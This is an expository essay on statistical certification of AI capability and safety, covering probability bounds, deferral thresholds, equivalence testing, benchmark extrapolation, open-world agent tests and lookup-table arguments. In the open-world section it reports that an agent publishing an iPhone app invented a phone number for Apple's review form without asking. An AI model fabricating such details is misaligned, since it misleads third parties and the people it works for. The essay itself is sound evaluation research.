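
Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe response once may get an unsafe one the next time. Testing only one response per prompt can easily miss this. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt is acceptable.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. BEAVER uses these probabilities to build a tree of partial responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one. A fixed program checks each completed response. Suppose that acceptable responses account for 70% of the probability so far, unacceptable ones for 12% and unfinished ones for 18%. The true probability of an acceptable response must then be between 70% and 88%. These limits have no sampling error and are valid whenever the search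 stops.

BEAVER labels a prompt risky if the upper limit is below 90%, safe if the lower limit is at least 90%, and open otherwise. The prompt in the example is risky, whatever the unfinished responses contain.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with publicly available weights. To certify a model over many prompts, they drew 300 at random for each of three tasks and applied the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of risky prompts. Each prompt combined an ordinary benchmark request with instructions meant to provoke a failure.

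| Task | What counts as a violation | Share of prompts certified risky, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | The response contains an email address from the Enron archive | At least 42% for every model |
| Secure code | The code matches a known insecure pattern | At least 27% for every model, and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Toxicity | A classifier scores the text as toxic | At least 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 83–90% for the other three |

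These certificates are better at showing that a model is risky than that it is safe. On the toxicity task, Qwen3-4B had 54 risky prompts, 142 safe ones and 104 open ones. The 54 risky prompts support the lower limit of 14% on the share of prompts that are risky. But any of the open prompts could also be risky, so the upper limit is about 58%. Sampling more prompts would do little to narrow this gap, which comes mainly from unfinished searches.

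BEAVER takes about two minutes per prompt for short responses. With the same computing budget, it certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as repeated sampling. But the responses were at most 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence or two, and the search grows rapidly with length. A hospital plan of several thousand words is far too long for it, and no program could check such a plan anyway. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

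The prompts for each task also came from only 50 benchmark requests, or 32 for secure code, each paired with 100 to 200 sets of instructions. Three hundred random draws support a conclusion about those few thousand combinations, but not about other requests.

### Letting a model answer only some questions

A system can also qualify for a certificate by declining some tasks. Jianru Shen's *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026) tested whether small models' stated confidence can be used to decide which questions to hand to a person. Each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The answer stood if the score reached a threshold. Otherwise, the question went to a person.

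Shen set each threshold with 200 questions and used the Clopper–Pearson method to limit the error rate among the answers that were kept. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so the calculation divides the permitted 5% chance of a wrong certificate by the number of candidates. This makes strict certificates harder to earn. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answered all 200 questions could make at most eight mistakes, or 4%, and still earn a certificate for an error rate below 10%.

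Eleven models took ARC-Challenge, a test of grade-school science questions, and TruthfulQA, a test where common misconceptions suggest the wrong answers. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test earned a certificate for an error rate of at most 20%, and none earned one for at most 10%. Qwen2.5-14B earned a certificate on each test. It answered 99.8% of new ARC questions, with 8.1% of those answers wrong, and 43.6% of new TruthfulQA questions, with 14.2% of those answers wrong. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B earned the third certificate, on ARC.

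A model can fail to get a certificate even if it would stay within the error limit. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of ARC questions right, slightly more than Qwen2.5-7B, so it could have answered every question and stayed well below the 20% limit. It got no certificate because its 200 calibration questions did not provide strong enough evidence.

Shen tested five models on TruthfulQA using thresholds set on ARC, which were meant to keep errors below 20%. All five models exceeded that limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, and Llama3.1-8B got about half of its accepted answers wrong. The thresholds had little effect because the models remained confident on the questions they answered wrongly.

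Shen also found that the correct option always came first in the version of TruthfulQA used for the study. A program that always answered "A" would have passed all 200 questions and received a certified success rate of 98.5%. The certificate would have been valid for a distribution in which "A" is always right. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program would have scored 24.8%.

### Which assumptions survive open-ended use

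All these certificates depend on a known task distribution, independent draws, correct scoring and an unchanged system. Evaluators can often ensure independent draws and an unchanged system by choosing tasks with a random number generator, starting each one in a fresh session, and freezing the version of the model and its tools. An agent that remembers earlier work or relies on live websites is harder to keep unchanged, because its memory or those websites may change during the test.

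Open-ended use undermines the other two assumptions. When no checker exists, the certificate covers only how often the judge accepts outputs. If the judge wrongly passes up to 5% of all outputs, a certified pass rate of 99% supports only a true success rate of at least 94%. The PAC-Bayes certificates described earlier can supply such a limit for a fixed distribution.

The task distribution is the bigger problem. A developer could sample last month's real requests, but the certificate would then cover only that month. Next month's requests may be different, partly because people bring harder work to a system once they find it is good. If one request in ten is of a kind missing from the sample, a certified success rate of 99% guarantees success on only about 89% of requests. The calculation doesn't limit how large the new share can be, and some of the impossibility arguments examined later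 start from this fact.

### Certifying that a capability is absent

If a system instead fails all *n* tasks, the same calculation gives an upper limit on its success rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) with 95% confidence, which is about 26% after ten failures and 1% after 300. A limit of 1% may be reassuring if the system will try once, but someone who can try 1,000 times might still get about ten successes. The lower limit stays at zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) observes for samples with no harmful responses, so these failures alone can't show whether the system can do the task at all.

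Splitting a long task into steps gives a much lower upper limit on an agent's success rate, but requires stronger assumptions. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a published evaluation in which an AI agent had to pass four milestones in order. Evaluators started the agent ten times from a prepared position at each milestone, and it failed all 40 times. Forty failures at the whole task would rule out only success rates above 8.8%, at the paper's confidence level of 97.5%. With ten failures at each milestone instead, the highest overall success rate that the results don't rule out occurs when the agent has an 8.8% chance of passing each one. It would then pass all four in a row with a probability of 0.088⁴, about 6 in 100,000.

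How many attempts the record covers depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the acceptable risk of completing the task is 1%, and each try at a milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the record covers 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact computer-assisted calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, it covers only ten.

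These figures also assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from a position it reaches by itself than from a prepared one, whatever has happened before, and that there is no other route to the goal. The first assumption would fail if the agent learned from its failures, or if a hidden common cause made all the steps succeed together. The 40 tests check neither assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier research in which milestone-based estimates could understate success on whole tasks.

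### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a randomised trial whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven of them could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet.

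Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the result is too imprecise to show that AI does not help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to about 2.6 times as likely.

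The trial was inconclusive because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for a success rate of 18.8% without AI, but at the rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results suggested that AI helped modestly. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers added after seeing the data, estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

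Certifying an absence requires a different test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends stating in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then checking whether the whole confidence interval falls within it. The trial's main result would have passed if a regulator had ruled beforehand that anything below a tripling was acceptable, but it would have failed if the limit had been a doubling. Choosing the limit after seeing the 2.62 would make the certificate worthless.

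If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded, a trial would need about 770 people in each group, ten times as many as took part, to have a 95% chance of ruling out a doubling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends at least 95% statistical power for studies of harmful assistance, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

European pesticide regulation offers a precedent. *Equivalence testing in pesticide risk assessment* (2026) explains that regulators often took a failure to detect harm as evidence of safety, even though small or noisy studies could miss large effects. Revised guidance on bees from 2023 moves towards requiring evidence that any harm is acceptably small. Under such a requirement, a company with a harmful product can no longer benefit from a poor study, because the study would not provide the evidence it needs.

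Even a large trial with a reassuring result would cover only the people and models in it. Hong and colleagues gave participants four hours of training in using AI and tested models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

### Conditions that are rare in tests and common in use

A more general limit applies to any black-box test, in which the evaluator sees a system's outputs but not its inner workings. Srivastava (2026) proves in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that a small number of tests cannot reliably measure the risk from conditions that are rare in testing but common in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested in almost no snow and then used in a snowy region.

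Suppose one test drive in 10,000 involves snow, and two cars behave identically except that one always fails in snow. After 1,000 random test drives, there is a 90% chance that neither car has been driven in snow, so their records look the same. A clean record would certify a failure rate of at most 0.3%, which would be true of both cars on the test distribution. But if the owner drives in snow on every trip, one car never fails and the other always does. Srivastava's theorem implies that any method of estimating this owner's failure rate from the 1,000 drives will be off by at least 22 percentage points on average for one of the two cars.

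An evaluator needs ln(1/η)/ε random tests to have a probability of at least 1 − η of seeing a behaviour that appears in a fraction ε of tests. If snow appears in one drive in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 30,000 drives. An evaluator who suspects that snow matters can test in snow directly, which takes far fewer drives. The theorem matters most for conditions that nobody has thought of, and a general assistant will meet many of those.

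The theorem shows that a short record without failures cannot rule out such a failure, not that any particular system has one. Srivastava concludes that assurance about the worst case also needs other safeguards, including monitoring during use. Monitoring would detect the car's fault on its first snowy trip, but only after the car had failed.

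## Inferring performance on tasks nobody has tested

A random sample of tasks supports claims about the distribution it came from, but general capability also covers tasks outside that distribution. The coding system in the earlier example might fix nearly every bug sampled from 500 Python projects. A hospital would want to know whether it can also repair the software in an infusion pump, and nobody can calculate that from the Python sample.

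According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a benchmark score supports a conclusion about further tasks from the same source if the evaluator has a large enough random sample and the model did not train on it. A wider conclusion needs a further assumption, which the evaluator has to support with evidence from elsewhere. For instance, researchers who treat progress on ImageNet as progress in classifying images generally assume that ImageNet represents other image collections well. An evaluator could avoid extrapolating if every other task reduced to the tested ones, a case the next section covers, but nobody knows of such a reduction for hospital plans.

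### Green emeralds and good test results

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why more observations of the same kind cannot supply the missing assumption. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined "grue" to describe things that are green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. The emeralds examined so far are also grue, so they fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for an emerald first examined after that date.

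Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, applies the puzzle to AI. A model that passes a law test may be good at legal reasoning in general, at answering questions about a supplied text, or only at spotting patterns from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the test results, but they imply different performance when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on finding last month's rulings. More questions written to the same rules may not show which description is right. The program that always answered "A" is a crude example. Its answers to 200 questions fit both "gives the true answer" and "gives the first answer", and shuffling the options showed which was right.

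Projecting a result means extending it from observed cases to unobserved ones. A result is projectible to new cases if the evidence justifies that extension, so projectibility has to be judged for each inference, not for a benchmark as a whole. Reynolds lists four sources of evidence for it: sampling the new cases directly, deliberately varying whatever might change the result, drawing on background knowledge about which differences matter, and repeating the study with a new family of models or at a new site.

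### Two sound inferences that do not chain

Arguments from a benchmark to a practical decision usually have several steps, and the argument can fail even if every step is sound. In one of Reynolds's examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions that come with the relevant texts, and lawyers who review a product's draft memos catch 99% of invented citations. Both findings can be true while a fifth of the reviewed memos are defective. This happens if the product's search misses a decisive case on 20% of requests and the reviewers look only for invented citations. The findings don't show that reviewed memos are nearly always right, because the benchmark didn't test search and the review study didn't count omissions.

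Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because they retrieve text from trusted databases. Reynolds cites a later test by Magesh and colleagues, in which tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

A chain of inferences can also fail when both studies cover the same systems, requests and defects. Suppose one study shows that systems with higher benchmark scores write drafts with fewer defects, and the other shows that reviewers catch 90% of all defects. A strong system and a weak one each write 1,000 drafts, with 20 and 180 defects respectively. If reviewers caught 90% of each system's defects, 2 of the strong system's and 18 of the weak one's would survive review. But the strong system's defects may be harder to spot, perhaps because they are mostly omissions. If reviewers catch 10 of its 20 defects and 170 of the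 weak system's 180, they still catch 90% overall, but ten defects survive from each system.

In symbols, let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the final result. The correct prediction is

*P*(*Z* | *B*) = Σ *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × *P*(*D* | *B*),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. The review study provides only *P*(*Z* | *D*). An evaluator can safely use that in place of *P*(*Z* | *D*, *B*) if, for drafts in the same state, the benchmark score carries no further information about how review will turn out.

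A law firm can avoid the chain by testing its own workflow. In Reynolds's constructed example, a firm samples 200 requests about termination clauses and 200 about notice periods. Reviewers find defects in one of the termination memos and 18 of the notice memos. The firm could approve the assistant for termination clauses alone, without deciding whether the model can reason about law in general. Although both kinds of request belong to employment law, a test of one would have been a poor guide to the other. A general assistant has too many uses for anyone to test each one this way, so some extrapolation is unavoidable.

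### Theories of capability

To predict results on new tasks, an evaluator needs a theory of what produced the results on the old ones. Jo and Wilson describe several such theories from educational testing. Most AI benchmarks implicitly rely on one of them, classical test theory, which defines capability as the average score over the question distribution and makes no predictions about questions outside that distribution.

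Item response theory assumes that each test-taker has one or more hidden abilities, and that the chance of a correct answer depends on those abilities and the question's difficulty. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates if they failed different questions. Cognitive diagnostic models treat capability as a list of skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1, for example, takes addition and subtraction. A test-taker who has both skills should solve any new problem that needs only those two, apart from occasional slips. Some of these models also link skills to their prerequisites, so that success at an advanced skill is evidence for the simpler ones it depends on.

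Each of these theories except the first supports some extrapolation, but they were designed for people. A student who can prove a hard theorem can almost certainly compare two decimals. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems but have also claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. This unevenness, often called "jagged intelligence", makes human prerequisites an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

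### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If a few underlying abilities account for most differences between models, then scores on tested tasks are informative about untested ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes the simplest version of this idea and gives each model a single number. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model with capability *C* should score

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should improve from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

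Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from published and in-house scores. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near the extremes give little information about its capability.

Models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that have taken several benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 60% on an easy test and model B scores 60% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model scored 90% on the easy test and 30% on the hard one. If the two tests have equal slopes, the formula predicts that B would score about 97% on the easy test and A about 7% on the hard one. Both predictions are extrapolations that nobody has tested.

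Most of the possible scores are missing in this way. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the combinations. They acknowledge that no single number can capture a model's capabilities, but used one to see how far the simplest approach would go.

#### Evidence for a common factor

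Among benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores, although it had been fitted to those same scores. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest. The capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

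Indices built from different tests also correlate strongly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) builds its own capability measure from a different set of benchmarks than the Epoch index and finds a correlation of 0.95 between the two across 118 model versions. Reynolds cites a study of 591 models and 12 tests in which Ilić and Gignac found a strong general factor, with models that did well on one test tending to do well on the others.

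These correlations come from groups that include both weak and strong models, which can make a common factor look more useful than it is. Height and vocabulary are closely correlated among children aged four to sixteen because both increase with age, but height is a very poor predictor of vocabulary among sixteen-year-olds. Newer models are likewise better than older ones at almost everything, so a high correlation across several years of models does not show that the index can predict which of two current models will do better on a new task.

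The common factor may also weaken over time. Reynolds describes Krakauer's analysis of four benchmarks, where one component accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023–2024 but only 64% once reasoning models arrived. Krakauer considers the result preliminary because four benchmarks are too few to confirm a second factor.

#### Where one number fails

The errors in the index's predictions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while several of Google's Gemini models did the opposite. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may have a low index value even if it is very capable in its own field. Adding people to the scale causes more trouble because some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI. To address this, a LessWrong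 post describes a Bayesian version of the index that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one.

The index cannot predict scores on a benchmark that no model has taken, because it learns a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of models that have taken it. The same limitation applies when the method is used on single tasks. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, adapts Epoch AI's method to rate each task by the ability at which an agent passes it half the time, and it derives those ratings from the agents' own runs. The resulting index ranks the agents almost exactly as their simple pass rates do, which suggests that the method is most useful for connecting different tests, not for ranking agents that all took the same one.

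### ADeLe

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", estimates a question's difficulty from its text, before any model has tried to answer it. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes the method. Earlier researchers had inferred underlying abilities from models' scores, with inconsistent results. According to the paper's supplement, one analysis found three factors and another found one. These factors depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Zhou and colleagues instead defined the abilities in advance.

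#### Rating what a question demands

They wrote 18 rubrics, each with levels from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

In a well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues' 2025 preprint uses this as an example of a question that might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the preprint's rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people who rated a sample.

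The ratings show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Each of the 20 benchmarks missed something its designers said it tested, tested something they didn't mention, or both. MedCalcBench, for example, is meant to test medical calculation, but it mostly tests whether a model can find the relevant details in a long text.

#### Fitting an ability profile

Each model then answers all the questions. To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand has a higher rating, plot the model's success rate at each level, and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences.

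An accuracy score depends on the mix of questions, but the ability estimate is meant to stay the same when the mix changes. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the selected science questions right. If someone copied the hardest questions hundreds of times, the model's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each difficulty level, and therefore its ability estimate, would not change.

Comparing a model's ability profile with a benchmark's demands can explain scores that look contradictory. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, though both supposedly test mathematical reasoning. The model's abilities in three kinds of reasoning are between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question rates no higher than 2 on any of the three, while typical ratings on the hard version of OlymMATH are 4 or 5.

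#### Predicting new results

For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to turn a question's ratings into a probability that the model will answer it correctly. They measured each program's accuracy by its AUROC. This is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

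| Questions to predict | AUROC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Tasks withheld from training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks withheld from training | 0.75 | 4 points |

A fine-tuned language model that read the questions' full text also reached 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it fell to 0.79 on withheld tasks and dropped much more sharply than ADeLe on withheld benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over to new material. But an AUROC of 0.75 means the program ranks one in four pairs in the wrong order. The four-point gap is also an average over many questions, so it does not limit the error on any particular new benchmark.

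Most of the decline on new benchmarks came from reasoning models. In the preprint, their AUROCs fell by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for other models. Zhou and colleagues think this is probably because the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and include too few questions that are hard enough for the best models. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, already got 84% of the questions right, so the shortage of hard questions would be worse for the models of late 2026.

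The withheld benchmarks were also text questions that a language model could grade reliably. Zhou and colleagues expect that tasks that are more open-ended will need better automated grading. GPT-4o could rate how much social understanding a hospital plan demands, but training the program to predict success requires hundreds of plans that someone has already marked as good or bad.

### Uneven performance

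Agents can be far better at one kind of work than at another. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, review recent long tests and find that agents cope well with long coding projects if they have the right supporting software, but are unreliable at using a computer by looking at its screen. The tasks they can complete that way are 10 to 100 times shorter than those they can complete in text. A prediction of their performance on visual tasks based on their coding would have been far too high.

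This gap does not disprove a common factor, since the Epoch formula can account for it by assigning a higher difficulty to visual tasks. But someone has to run the agents to learn that difficulty, because we can't infer it from how long a task takes a person.

Differences between models with similar overall scores are harder to reconcile with a single ability. In Zhou and colleagues' preprint, Llama-3.1-405B got 68% of the questions right, and the small DeepSeek model, about a thirtieth of its size, got 70%. Larger models generally knew more, while reasoning models such as DeepSeek's were better at logic and mathematics, so these two models probably fail on different questions. Two models could also have the same index value even though one usually guesses when it does not know a fact and the other usually says so. A hospital that needs the second kind of assistant could not use the index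 to tell them apart.

Averages can also hide instability within one model. Reynolds examines 32 pairings of a model and a benchmark in which researchers had added irrelevant text to the questions. In a typical pairing, the overall score changed by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average. Gains on some questions had cancelled losses on others. A certificate based on the overall score would not show this, even though a user who always asks the same kind of question might see only the losses.

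### Open-world evaluations

Evaluators can give a system one piece of real work and study closely what it does, instead of predicting its performance on such work from test questions. Kapoor and colleagues argue for such tests, which they call open-world evaluations. The tasks are long and messy, and often involve live websites or real customers. Evaluators run each task once or a few times, help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and read the logs instead of relying on a score.

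Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmark scores may overstate an agent's ability, because developers can train models on any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically. Scores may also understate ability if an agent fails only because it can't pass a website's check for human users. Evaluators can remove that obstacle by hand in one long test but not in hundreds of short ones.

The CRUX research collaboration began by asking an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app. The agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and only one was the agent's fault, because it lost track of login details it already had.

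Recording only that the agent passed would have left out much of what happened. The logs show that the agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing. The test cost roughly $1,000, of which $25 went on building and submitting the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

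#### Why these tests are hard to repeat

The test depended on Apple's rules and reviewers, which can change. An agent that repeats the task next year may also find a description of this test online, which would make success less informative. Other evaluators might make different decisions about when to help. Kapoor and colleagues, for instance, had to judge whether the software crash was the agent's fault, and decided it was not. Publishing the logs lets outsiders check the analysis but not reproduce the run.

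With so few runs, luck can also outweigh real differences between agents, so Kapoor and colleagues advise against ranking models this way. One success in one attempt would certify no more than a 5% success rate even if the evaluators had drawn the task at random, but they chose it deliberately. The success does prove that an agent can get an app into the store with very little help, so they warned Apple about automated spam four weeks before publishing.

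The experiment provides less evidence about related tasks. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection, which is a routine part of publishing apps.

### How each assumption could fail

Each way of reaching untested tasks relies on an assumption that its own data cannot establish, but that a further test could refute.

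| Method | Extra assumption | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of studies | Knowing the intermediate result makes the earlier score irrelevant to the final one | Reviewers catch a smaller share of defects from high-scoring systems |
| Epoch index | One ability determines how models compare on the new benchmark | Models with lower index values often beat models with higher ones |
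| ADeLe | The ratings capture what makes a question hard for the model | Success rates differ widely between two sets of questions with the same ratings |
| Open-world evaluation | The task poses the same obstacles as the work it represents | The same agent, with the same budget and help, fails at a similar task |

The assumptions behind the Epoch index and ADeLe partly fail. Ho and colleagues' results for Claude and Gemini contradict a strict version of the Epoch index's assumption, and the drop in ADeLe's AUROC on new benchmarks suggests that its ratings miss something. Either method could still support a certificate if someone showed that its errors stay small on the relevant kind of task.

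To show this, evaluators have to write down a prediction, and how large an error would refute it, before they see the results. The tasks they withhold must also match the claim, as Reynolds explains. They have to withhold whole kinds of task to test a prediction about new kinds, and wait for some of next year's work to test a prediction about that work. Withholding random questions tests only the distribution they have already sampled.

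## Using interrogation to rule out memorised answers

A system that has stored the answers to a fixed test can pass it without being able to do anything else. Live interrogation makes this harder because the examiner invents questions on the spot and can follow up on replies. Alan Turing proposed the best-known version in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. The judge may raise any subject, so the Turing test looks like a test of general capability. Philosophers have asked ever since whether a machine could pass it just by looking up its replies.

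### Block's table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge using only stored replies. A team of writers prepares one sensible reply to everything the judge could type at each point in the conversation, perhaps the reply a particular person would give. The machine stores these replies as a branching tree. During the test, it finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the reply stored there.

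This machine would converse for an hour as well as Aunt Bertha, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies came from the people who wrote them. A longer test only requires a bigger tree, so Block concludes that good behaviour, or even the capacity for it, is not enough for intelligence, which also depends on how the machine produces that behaviour.

Block estimated the size of the tree by supposing that 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He did not see the size as a problem, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence as the ability to converse sensibly. If that definition were right, an unintelligent machine with that ability would be logically impossible, but Block had described such a machine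 without contradiction.

A capability certificate has to meet a lower standard, because its evidence only has to be hard to fake under our laws of physics. It doesn't have to rule out a cheating method that would be too large to fit in the universe.

The tree grows so fast because every question multiplies the number of possible conversations. Even if the judge can choose from only 20 questions at each turn, the number grows 20-fold with each turn.

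| Turns | Replies the judge sees | Replies the machine must store for the last turn alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 400 |
| 3 | 3 | 8,000 |
| 10 | 10 | About 10 trillion |
| 62 | 62 | About 5 × 10⁸⁰ |

The last figure is larger than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰.

### Shieber's reply

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), Stuart Shieber uses this growth to argue against Block. He compares the judge to the verifier in an interactive proof, but does not claim that the Turing test is a formal protocol.

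Shieber separates three conditions that might be enough for intelligence. The weakest is that the machine gives sensible replies on some occasion, which random typing could do by luck. A stronger condition is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge might say, and Block's table has that capacity. The strongest adds that the machine's storage must not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. The table fails this last condition, but Block objects that the condition concerns the inside of the machine, which behaviour can't reveal. Shieber argues that behaviour can reveal whether a machine meets the condition, given one assumption about physics.

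His argument starts with sampling. A machine counts as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions. The judge draws *k* sequences at random, and the machine passes if it replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. A machine without the capacity passes with probability below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 140 million for 300. This bound is loose, since the exact probability for 100 sequences is below 1 in 3 million.

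If a machine's designer knew the 100 sequences in advance, the machine could store replies to only those. But a machine that can handle half of all possible sequences by lookup alone must store a reply for each one it handles. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of plausible texts roughly doubles with each character the judge adds. A machine that passes a long enough test therefore either has an astronomically large store or does not work by lookup alone.

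The assumption about physics rules out the first possibility. Shieber imagines a store that fills the observable universe, with one bit in every cube one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) on a side. Storing anything more finely would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. This gives at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. A table of that size can cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Errors in the estimate hardly matter, because doubling the store adds only one more character. Even a store of 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would cover only about 800 words.

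Shieber concedes Block's point that passing the Turing test does not logically imply that a machine is intelligent, or even that it is not a lookup table. He replaces logical proof with statistical proof, which leaves a tiny chance of error and depends on the limit on storage. He claims only to have answered Block, so another argument against the Turing test might still succeed.

### The longest test a table could pass

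Shieber (2014) refined the calculation in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*. He assumed a speaking rate of 200 words per minute, five characters per word and one bit per character.

| Store | Longest test the table could pass |
|---|---|
| The observable universe, with one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| The same density, but a signal must cross the store's radius and return during the test | 26.9 seconds |
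| The same round trip, with storage limited by surface area | 18.0 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

A store the size of the universe would be useless because a round trip to its far side would take billions of years, even at the speed of light. To answer within the test, the store can have a radius of at most 13.5 light-seconds, whatever the size or age of the universe. The limit based on surface area comes from work on quantum gravity, and it is stricter because a sphere's surface area grows more slowly than its volume.

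These times cover only the judge's side of the conversation, because the table needs just one reply to each thing the judge says. Typing is slower than speech, so at 40 words a minute the 36.6 seconds become about three minutes, which is still short for a conversation.

A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. By the same arithmetic, a table of that size would be too small to cover all questions of 44 characters, or about nine words, even with only one bit per reply. If such a model replies sensibly to long questions that nobody could have predicted, it isn't relying on a stored reply to each one, though it may still be piecing together memorised fragments.

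### McDermott on the lookup table

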